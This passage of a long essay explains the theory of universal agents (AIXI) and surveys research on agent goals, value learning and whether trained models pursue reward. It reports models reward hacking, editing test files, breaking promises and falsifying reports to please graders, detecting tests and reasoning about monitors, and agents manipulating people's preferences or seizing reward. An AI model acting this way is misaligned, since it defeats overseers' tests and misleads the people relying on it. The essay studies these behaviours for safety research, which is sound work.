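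A utility function with no upper limit causes a different problem. Suppose the firm wants the utility to equal the number of parcels delivered, however large. AIXI considers every computable environment, including some where the number of deliveries is enormous. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, but a few extra bits can increase the number of deliveries by a much larger factor than they reduce the weight. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) proves that for a broad class of unbounded utility functions, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot compare policies. With finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is always bounded, so Wyeth and Hutter's condition also rules out this problem.

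### When a hypothesis stops predicting

Some of AIXI's environment programs print some percepts and then run forever without printing another, and AIXI cannot identify them all in advance. If programs that will print nothing more make up 10% of the remaining weight, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to only 90%.

A designer who uses a general utility function has to decide what the missing 10% means. Wyeth and Hutter discuss two interpretations. Under the "death" interpretation, the history ends there, and the designer must assign a utility to the unfinished history. Under the "ignorance" interpretation, the history continues, but the hypothesis gives no information about how. To handle ignorance cautiously, they study the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation.

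The choice can change what the agent should do. In an example from the paper, the agent chooses 1 or 2 in each cycle and receives a reward of that size. A reward in cycle t has a weight of 2⁻ᵗ. Each time the agent chooses 2, there is a 50% chance that the percepts stop before the reward arrives. The values of two simple policies are:

| Policy | Death | Ignorance, assuming the worst |
|---|---|---|
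| Always choose 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Choosing 2 is too dangerous under the death interpretation but better under the ignorance interpretation, where even the worst continuation gives the smallest possible reward, 1, in each cycle. The two interpretations agree when the smallest possible reward is 0, as is usual for AIXI, because the worst continuation then gives no reward, just as death does.

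If all rewards are negative, an agent that interprets silence as death may try to die, because death ends its losses. The cautious agent instead expects the worst reward forever. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silent programs tend to indicate death, but they acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. The designer therefore has to specify how good an unfinished life is, or how cautious the agent should be about what it cannot predict.

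### Scoring the world instead of the percepts

A utility function over histories still scores only what the agent does and perceives, so a robot might satisfy it with convincing pictures of delivered parcels. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that the agent score its model of the world instead. His example is his dogs, which he can't see or hear as he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and is satisfied that they are reasonably happy. He is judging the dogs in his mental model, which he inferred from earlier observations.

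Hibbard's agent first finds the single program q that best explains its history, taking into account both how well the program fits and how short it is. It then scores the possible sequences of the program's internal states, z, and averages the scores:

```
u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)
       z
```

For the parcel robot, z might include the location of each parcel, even when no camera can see it.

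In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent scores a point whenever its last action matches the current value of an observable bit in the environment. The bit is set to a random value every fourth cycle and otherwise stays the same. An agent that watches the bit can predict it with certainty in three cycles out of four and is right half the time in the fourth, for an average score of 0.875. The agent could also overwrite its own view of the bit, as with a delusion box, but it chooses not to because it would lose track of the real bit and average only 0.5.

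Hibbard argues that such agents generally need accurate observations to achieve high utility. The exception he notes is an environment without randomness, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything and gains nothing from further observation. He supports his case against self-delusion with two worked examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. Everitt and Hutter later proved that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the part of the state that self-delusion leaves unchanged. They also point out that other utility functions can create this incentive, such as one that scores each state by the reward the agent receives there.

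Hibbard also considers whether the agent might rewrite its utility function to make it easier to satisfy. He proves that it will not if the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and the agent modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The agent judges any change by its current utility function, and a future self with a different goal would do no better by that standard.

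### Finding a parcel in an unfamiliar model

The designer has to refer to something inside q to write u_q, but the agent only learns q after the designer has finished. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as descriptions, photographs, recordings or tables of numbers, that it can match to structures in its model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later.

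Hibbard distinguishes three levels of prior knowledge about the environment. If the designer knows it completely, as in chess, the utility function can refer to it directly. If the designer knows something about it, as with the physical world, specifications can work. If the designer knows nothing about it, a model-based utility function is impossible. AIXI can run without any such knowledge, but Hibbard points out that assuming the reward "accurately tells the agent what it should be doing" already requires significant knowledge. This seems right, because AIXI will maximise any reward signal but serves its designers' purpose only if somebody has connected that signal to something they want.

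Specifications are even harder to use with AIXI, which keeps a weighted set of programs instead of one best model. In principle, AIXI could score the internal states of every program and average the results, but the programs have only their actions and percepts in common. One may contain a list of objects and their positions, another may simulate particles, and a third may generate camera images without representing any objects. A function that rewards parcels at the right doors has to find the parcels in each program, or determine that the program contains none.

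Photographs may not be enough to identify a parcel. If the designer supplies photographs of successful deliveries, the closest match may be the parcel in one program and the robot's camera image in another. The designer would then have the same problem as with the magic box, whose display and camera always showed the same number.

Even an agent with a single model can find its goal undefined when it replaces that model with a better one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the old definition no longer applies.

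De Blanc proposes translating the utility function from the old model to the new one. The agent searches for two mappings, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible. In his test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five squares. The best of ten searches matched the ends with the ends, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third.

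This mapping preserves the goal of standing at the right end. But if the goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares, the same mapping would give a utility of 1 to the new fourth square and about 0.5 to the middle one, even though that is the third from the left. The old goal doesn't determine which new square is correct, so the rule for translating it becomes part of the goal. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

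AIXI avoids this kind of crisis because its utility depends only on percepts, and the set of possible percepts never changes. De Blanc still finds this approach unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and a reward is only a proxy for those changes.

### Learning the goal from evidence

Dewey also proposed an agent that doesn't know its utility function at the start. This *value learner* has a pool of possible utility functions and a rule that gives the probability of each one after any history:

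```
value = Σ P(h) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)
        h        U
```

The agent scores each possible history with every utility function in the pool, weights each score by the probability that the function represents the true goal given that history, and averages the results over the possible histories.

The essay *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can bring someone a sandwich at home or at work. The right utility function depends on where the person is. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60% chance that the person is at work, and that a delivery to the right place is worth 1. Flying straight to the workplace then has an expected value of 0.6. If the drone can first find out where the person is, and doing so subtracts 0.05, the expected value rises to 0.95. The drone therefore has a reason to learn the goal before acting, even without a reward signal.

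The designer still has to supply P(U | h), the rule for what counts as evidence about the goal. AIXI needs no such rule for its hypotheses about the environment, because they predict percepts and AIXI can discard any whose predictions fail. A utility function makes no predictions on its own, so "bring the sandwich to the workplace" is consistent with any sequence of camera images. The drone cannot learn whether this is the right goal unless a rule connects the images to what the person wants.

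One possible connection is a set of labelled examples, such as recordings of deliveries that people have marked as good or bad. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses open problems in learning what to value from labelled data. The rule would have to state what the labels refer to and how reliable they are. If all the good examples happen to show sunny days, the agent also needs some reason not to conclude that people value sunshine.

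### A game in which both players want the same thing

If people usually act to achieve their goals, their behaviour offers more evidence of those goals than labels do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses this assumption to infer a reward function from what someone does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with letting a robot adopt the reward function it infers. A robot that watches people in the morning might start trying to get coffee for itself. Also, someone who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it poorly, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do if something goes wrong.

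Their alternative, which many researchers now call an *assistance game*, has two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its values. The robot sees the human's actions and the state of the world, and chooses its own actions to maximise a reward that it cannot calculate exactly. The robot therefore has a reason to learn about θ, and the human has a reason to teach it, without the designers adding either as a separate goal.

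In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. θ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the robot initially considers all values equally likely. The human goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples. If the robot expects this behaviour, it learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. A human who takes the robot into account makes one of each, and the robot concludes that the two items are about equally valuable.

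| The human makes | Reward from the human's items | The robot makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 in reward and gains 4.1. Making one of each is better whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if these earn less immediate reward.

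They also tested this idea with simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid before it navigated alone. A human who wasn't trying to teach went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching human also visited other valuable places. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations than after the others. It did best when it expected the human to be moderately rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't tell which of many goals led to the path it saw.

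An assistance game has no reward signal for the robot to seize, and a robot that falsified its view of the human would only lose information. But instead of specifying a reward, the designer has to specify a model of the human, which means listing the possible goals, assigning them probabilities, and describing how a person with each goal would behave. The game also assumes that there is only one person, who knows θ, and that θ never changes. The residents and motorists who disagree about a car's speed share no θ for the car to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending the game to groups with competing goals. They also acknowledge that designers cannot program real people to follow their half of the best joint policy.

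### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a robot cannot learn both a person's goal and a model of the person from observation alone. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner p that turns R into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

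To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Even then, every reward function fits, because some planner turns it into that behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian always steps out of the parcel robot's way. At least five explanations fit perfectly:

| The person's goal | How the person plans | What a robot serving this goal would do |
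|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Usually chooses well | Keep clear of the person |
| Cause collisions | Usually chooses badly, in exactly the opposite way | Drive at the person |
| None | Behaves this way whatever the goal | Anything at all |
| Do exactly what the person already does | Always takes the best immediate action | Help the person keep every habit, good or bad |
| Do anything else | Always takes the worst immediate action | Interfere with everything the person does |

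Some ambiguity about goals is harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Other ambiguity can be resolved by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. But more observation can't resolve the ambiguity discussed here, because the observer has already seen everything there is to see. Without further assumptions, an agent that acts on its best guess risks at least half the worst possible loss, as Everitt and colleagues proved for arbitrarily corrupted rewards.

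AIXI gives more weight to explanations that are shorter programs, but this does not solve the problem either. Given the shortest pair of planner and goal that fits the person's behaviour, a short additional program can run the planner on the goal to get the person's policy, then construct the third, fourth or fifth explanation in the table from that policy. Each of these explanations is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest possible one. The second explanation is about as long as the first, since it only reverses the sign of the goal and makes the planner reverse it back.

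Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than these alternatives. Their evidence includes the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, affects how much people will pay for something. A full explanation would have to specify the size of this effect for each product and person. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable explanation therefore has to include many judgements that the behaviour does not determine.

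The conjecture matters because the robot's behavior depends on how much the explanations differ in length. Suppose only the first two explanations were left, and the reversed one was 5 bits longer. It would have 1/32 of the other's weight, and a robot that averaged the two goals would still keep clear of pedestrians. No observation could lower that ratio, but the reversed explanation would do little harm. If the reasonable explanation instead needs 1,000 more bits than its rivals, its weight is smaller than theirs by a factor of about 10³⁰¹, and the robot will practically ignore it. As with Leike and Hutter's reference machines, someone could choose a programming language in which the reasonable explanation is the shortest, but they would first have to know what that explanation was.

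Still, people often agree about what others want and when they have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely goals and roughly rational behaviour that observation alone could not have taught them. They hope that a robot could work out the rest from a small set of these assumptions. One might be that people usually mean what they say about their own wishes, though it needs exceptions for politeness, jokes and pressure.

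The theorem does not cover evidence other than behaviour, such as brain scans. A scan showing how a person's brain chose an action might rule out the reversed explanation, which assumes calculations that the brain may not perform. But the observer would still need some assumption about which brain processes represent goals and which are biases, so the designer would have to specify that assumption instead.

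### Agents that influence what they learn

Everitt and Hutter distinguish between an agent that deludes itself to satisfy a fixed utility function and one that shifts the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. The second can happen because a value learner scores each possible future by the utility function it would then believe to be correct, so it can raise its score by changing that belief.

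Suppose the parcel robot thinks it equally likely that its manager wants fast or quiet deliveries. Fast deliveries are easy and would achieve a utility of 1 if that is the goal. Quiet ones are harder and would achieve 0.6 if that is the goal. The robot can ask a neutral question, which the manager will answer truthfully, or a leading question, to which the manager will always answer "fast". If the robot's rule takes every answer at face value, the two plans are worth:

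```
neutral question:  0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
leading question:  1 × 1               = 1.0
```

The robot asks the leading question. It would do so even if the leading question delayed its deliveries and lowered the utility by 0.1 under either goal, because 0.9 is still more than 0.8. Yet the leading question would then be worse than the neutral one whatever the manager really wants. If the manager wants speed, the robot achieves a utility of 0.9 instead of 1, and if the manager wants quiet, the robot delivers the wrong way.

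*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) identifies conditions under which some kinds of agent have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. A designer can make the parcel robot indifferent by adding a bonus of 0.4 whenever the answer is "quiet", so that both answers are worth 1. The robot then gains nothing from asking the leading question and will avoid it if it takes any extra effort. But the robot also gains nothing from learning the truth, so it will toss a coin to decide the answer if that takes less effort than asking the neutral question. The designer also has to calculate the right bonus for every way the robot might influence the answer.

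In 2020 Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg described a more general condition. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent can steer it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. In the example, a process that the robot cannot rig satisfies:

```
Σ P(h | π) · P(fast | h) = 0.5    for every policy π
h
```

The robot may expect to become more certain about the goal, but the belief it expects to hold on average must not depend on what it does. The neutral question meets this condition because the probability of "fast" ends up at 1 half the time and at 0 the other half. The leading question breaks it by always raising the probability to 1. A better rule would leave the probability at 0.5 after a leading question, because the answer contains no information. The robot would then expect only 0.5 from asking it, even without the delay, and would ask the neutral question.

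Armstrong and his co-authors also define a stronger condition, under which the agent learns its goal only from facts about the environment that its actions do not change. They prove that nobody can rig such a process. In an assistance game, θ is such a fact because it is fixed before the robot acts. The designer still has to choose the fact. A manager who has never thought about noise may have no preference about it that the robot could discover, and may form one only while answering.

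The robot could also change the manager's preference itself. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard considers an agent that first learns a model of every person's values and then acts to satisfy them on average. If it scores each future by the values people will have in that future, it has a reason to make those values easier to satisfy. Suppose customers rate quiet deliveries at 0.9 and noisy ones at 0.3, but would rate noisy ones at 1 if the robot persuaded them that noise means good service. The robot's best plan would then be to persuade them.

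Hibbard's solution is to score the future by people's current values. The agent models each person as they are now, lets this simulated person explore a simulated future, and asks them to rate it from 0 to 1. Judging by their current values, the customers would rate the noisy future at 0.3, so the robot has no reason to persuade them. The agent also counts only people who already exist, because otherwise it could create people who are easy to please.

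The designer has to choose when to record people's values. If the agent never updates them, it will keep serving values that people have since abandoned for good reasons. Hibbard wants the agent to relearn its model periodically, perhaps in every cycle. But an agent that adopts people's new values at each update may also adopt changes that it caused by accident or that somebody else caused on purpose. To exclude these changes, the designer would need a rule for distinguishing learning from manipulation.

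## Whether trained models pursue their reward

Each agent described so far has a formula for its goal, either a sum of rewards or an average over possible utility functions. Developers of current AI systems don't write such a formula into their models, but train neural networks and use reward to adjust them. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would take control of its reward. Their argument is about agents that choose actions in order to obtain reward, and it is not obvious that training produces such an agent.

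### What reward does to a network

AIXI chooses each action for the reward it expects to follow. A neural network is a very large formula that turns an input into probabilities for different actions, and it need not predict reward at all. Its adjustable numbers are called weights. In *policy gradient* methods, a common way of training networks by reinforcement learning, each round has three steps:

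1. The network attempts a task, choosing actions at random according to its probabilities.
2. A grader, which may be a person or a program, gives the attempt a reward.
3. The training algorithm changes the weights slightly, to make the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely.

Suppose the parcel robot had a single weight, w, and rang the doorbell with a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 0 it rings half the time. When it rings and the firm sends a reward of 1, a simple version of the algorithm increases w by 1 minus the current probability. The first rewarded ring raises w to 0.5 and the probability to 62%, and a second raises the probability to 71%.

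The robot now rings more often, but nothing in it predicts reward, and it never needed to observe the reward. If the firm stops both the training and the rewards, the robot will keep ringing 71% of the time, while AIXI would look for another source of reward. But a real network has billions of weights, enough to contain a model of the grader and a plan for getting high scores from it.

### Turner's case against the reward-maximising network

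Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that training is unlikely to produce a network whose main goal is reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose reward over completing the task if it could have only one. The essay focuses on policy gradient methods.

In Turner's main example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. The AI's computations at those moments are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the AI learns what the button does. Pressing it would strengthen the AI's tendency to press it again, but its training so far has given it no reason to want that. If the AI cares about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because training itself to press buttons would make it tidy less.

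Training selects for networks that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't imply they pursue it, since evolution selected for animals that leave many descendants without making that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case of this sort, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

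Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward. Turner argues that they don't apply in practice, because they require the agent to explore far more than any sensible agent would. For example, a learner would have to try a drug on the other side of the world to learn that it is extremely rewarding.

Turner accepts that AIXI maximises reward and would seize its reward, but he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit. He concludes more broadly that designers should treat reward as a schedule for strengthening certain computations, not as a measure of how good outcomes are. If he is right, which goals a sum of rewards can express would matter much less for trained networks, though not for AIXI.

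### Why training might favour it anyway

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in a comment on Turner's essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to perform better by choosing the actions it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore select for reward-seeking over time. Christiano also considered the comparison with people weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for high reward.

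The size of the advantage depends on how accurate the grader is. Suppose the firm's grader rewards considerate deliveries in 95 situations out of 100, but in the other five rewards a photograph that hides the damage to a parcel. A robot that aims for considerate delivery earns 95, and one that correctly predicts the grader earns 100. With a perfect grader they would earn the same, and training would favor neither. Lukas Finnveden similarly argued in the comments that if people rate an AI's work, the AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highly.

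Christiano also argued that an agent which has not explored everything would plausibly come to want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes replied that the two may well coincide in the first few examples, so the agent might come to want either. Richard Ngo agreed, and added that such an agent may settle on other goals before training finds the best policy. Byrnes also doubted that a small advantage in reward always determines which policy training produces, because training techniques can favour policies that earn slightly less. The disagreement is therefore partly about how often training exposes a network to cases where task completion and reward differ.

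High reward also doesn't show what motivates a network. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that a network could behave in a highly rewarded way because it wants reward, has a collection of habits for different situations, or has some unrelated long-term goal. The parcel robot with five extra habits for its five odd situations, for example, would also earn 100. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and leads to rewarded behaviour without unnecessary reasoning, but adds that several similar goals have the same advantages.

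### When cheating on tests changes other behaviour

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. The models cheated by *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in ways the designers did not intend. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, because outsiders have no access to Anthropic's models or training tasks.

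One experiment used programming problems that were vulnerable to three hacks. In one version, the instructions described the hacks and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the instructions did not mention the hacks, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts that described them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any program that passed the tests, whether or not it used a hack.

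All four models learned to cheat in most runs when the instructions included the hacks, even though they were asked not to, and two of the four did with the documents alone. The effect on other behaviour was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, a small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general questions. Its overall misalignment score was 12.8%. Some of this misalignment may not come from cheating, because a model trained the same way with the hacks disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

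Framing a colleague does not make a program pass its tests, so the result fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens broader dispositions, better than it fits an agent that calculates how to get more reward. This is not reassuring, because the designers wanted neither those dispositions nor such an agent.

### Thinking about the grader

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for networks that think about their grading. They examined OpenAI's o3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, during a part of its training that rewarded ability and came before any safety training. They ran the same alignment tests, which were not part of the training, on copies of the model saved at different stages, called checkpoints.

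The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about rewards, graders and monitors in general, both on these tests and on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the increase, which also occurred in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Some copies of the model searched the files for a grader.

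Thinking about a grader is not the same as working for it, however. A student can wonder what the examiner wants and still answer honestly. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore tested whether o3 would act differently if it held different beliefs about what the grader rewards:

1. They wrote two sets of realistic documents. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other reverses the two preferences.
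2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what is rewarded or preferred, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same coding task. Each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work.

The documents put the grader and the leadership in conflict because a model might otherwise assume that its developers want whatever the grader rewards. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

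| Checkpoint of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could falsify a report, and in trivial matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and invented EU laws, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The increase was weaker and less certain on some tests.

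The result on quotation marks is in one way more informative than the one on promises. A model that breaks its promise still finishes the task, which it may want to do for reasons other than pleasing the grader. Pleasing the grader is the only reason to prefer the grader's quotation marks. This is strong evidence against the view that trained networks ignore their reward, but the method cannot show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its weights. The evidence for the increase also comes from a single training run.

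Højmark and colleagues also cite work by Anthropic, which found that Claude Fable 5 had distinct internal representations for tasks that were easier and harder to hack. When researchers pushed the network's activity away from its representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward in training. So a network, unlike the doorbell robot, can represent its grader and use that representation to score well.

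### From pleasing a grader to controlling the signal

According to the argument about universal agents, an agent will seize the reward signal and defend it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by wanting to learn how they were scored. This is weaker than the behaviour the argument predicts, because an agent could want to know the scoring rule either to control its score or to do well by the rule.

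Two models trained by Redwood Research came closer to tampering, because they learned to edit the files containing the tests that determined their reward. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to both. The version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points after it learned to cheat, compared with 2 before. Since the documents never mentioned editing test files, the cheating seems to have come with a more general readiness to please the grader.

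Still, these models learned to edit the files because they did so during training and received reward for it. AIXI could tamper at its first chance, only because it predicted a gain. Turner considered an agent that hits its reward button by accident while exploring, and advised keeping the button out of reach until the agent can model the effects of pressing it. It is difficult to keep tests out of a coding agent's reach when they are ordinary files on the same computer.

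The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term planning. Cohen's argument requires an agent that will give up reward now to secure much more later. A typical coding task ends with a single grade, and a model that pursues only that grade has little reason to take over anything. Højmark and colleagues note that their measurements mostly use short, fairly simple programming tasks. None of these results shows a model sacrificing its grade on one task to gain control over its grades on later ones.

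Safety training also makes it harder to tell whether models pursue their reward. Between the late checkpoint and the released version of o3, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts in a test about falsifying logs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. They could not tell whether, in the first test, o3 had stopped thinking about oversight or had only stopped writing about it. Apollo Research had a related difficulty with a later OpenAI model, Astra, which falsified data labels in just 0.17% of runs, but in 41–51% of samples mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

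### Goals learned from text

Language models are first trained to predict text, so reward is only one source of their behaviour. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that text prediction has become the main training method for leading systems, whereas AIXI's goal dates from a time when reinforcement learning looked more promising. A model that has learned to continue descriptions of honest assistants, careful engineers or ruthless traders can behave like any of them before it receives any reward.

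The text a language model is trained on also describes rewards and graders. Turner had asked why a network early in its training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. A language model might do so because it has read about reward, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen thoughts it already has. Turner acknowledged in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case.

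Developers can use text to teach a model a character, and Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested how well such a character lasts through later training with rewards. They taught a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, a set of rules that included honesty, never gaming an evaluation, and a preference for six particular cheeses. They trained it first on documents about the rules, then on example answers, and finally with rewards from a judge that checked its answers against the rules. The cheeses served as a check on this training, since the original model rarely chose them and the trained model almost always did.

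The next stage rewarded cheating on coding tasks. Without the character training, the model's rate of cheating on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models with the character training also learned to cheat on coding tasks, even when some of their rewards still came from following the rules. But they still cheated less than the original model on written tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it used words like "grateful". The models thus still partly followed the rule against gaming evaluations in situations unlike those where breaking it had been rewarded, which looks more like a collection of habits than a single goal.

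Changing what a model believes about cheating may not be enough either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The aim was for the model to learn to cheat on tests without becoming worse in other ways, but it still became more widely misaligned after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat.

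## Whether AI needs a formal definition

Developers trained these language models without starting from an exact definition of the AI problem. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) explains what such a definition is for by comparing it to minimax, the backward search that Shannon described for chess. Minimax specifies in principle how to play any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Most programs for such games use approximations of minimax, so their programmers know what they are approximating. Hutter wants AIXI to have the same role for AI in general.

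Hutter's 2003 paper uses RSA encryption to show how the definition separates what an agent should do from how to compute it. RSA uses the product of two large prime numbers as a public key. Anyone who knows the two primes can decrypt a message with a short program, and the key determines the primes. The full decryption method therefore has a short description, and AIXI, which ignores computing time, needs very little experience to learn it. A real computer could not find the primes in a reasonable time. Hutter conceded that he might seem to have moved the AI problem "just to a different level", but he considered it real progress to have only computational questions left.

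A formal definition can also provide a measure of intelligence. Hutter expects such a measure to let researchers compare approaches and judge progress, much as exact definitions of energy and temperature helped physicists. In *From AGI to ASI*, Tim Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Legg, use the Legg–Hutter score this way, placing human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale, with AIXI at the top. But they do not apply the score literally, and they explain superintelligence by comparing it with people. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

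They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a training method. To compare it with a trained model, one would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is guaranteed to outperform it only once the range of tasks is wide enough.

### Proofs about motives

Ring and Orseau could work out what an agent would do with a delusion box without building the agent, because they had stated exactly what it maximises. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that testing cannot replace this kind of analysis. Both authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very capable AI.

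Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want to know exactly what problem a system should solve, and why a particular practical system can be expected to solve it. Theorists can already work on the first question, but the second has to wait until such systems exist.

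Jacob Cannell, commenting on a later essay by Soares, preferred to test safety by experiment. He would start with a population of childlike AIs and keep the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent. He asked whether anyone could guarantee the safety of future human populations either. His point about guarantees is fair, but a test on weak agents may miss a motive that only matters once an agent can act on it. Proofs have a different weakness, because a theorem about AIXI applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model pursues reward as AIXI does.

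### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares wrote that essay in 2015 to explain MIRI's approach. He asks the reader to imagine programming a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, to make as much diamond as possible. He defines diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Soares points out that nobody knows how to write this program. A brute-force agent could find environment programs that fit its observations, but it would then have to locate the carbon atoms inside them, just as the parcel robot would have to locate its parcels.

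Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A programmer could write a limited version of AIXI that would learn to answer very well, because the agent only has to predict the score. (If the agent could damage the box, it would probably open it and change the score.) This problem needs only a practical method. In the diamond case, by contrast, people don't know what to compute even with unlimited resources, and Soares takes this as a sign that they are missing some of the concepts they need.

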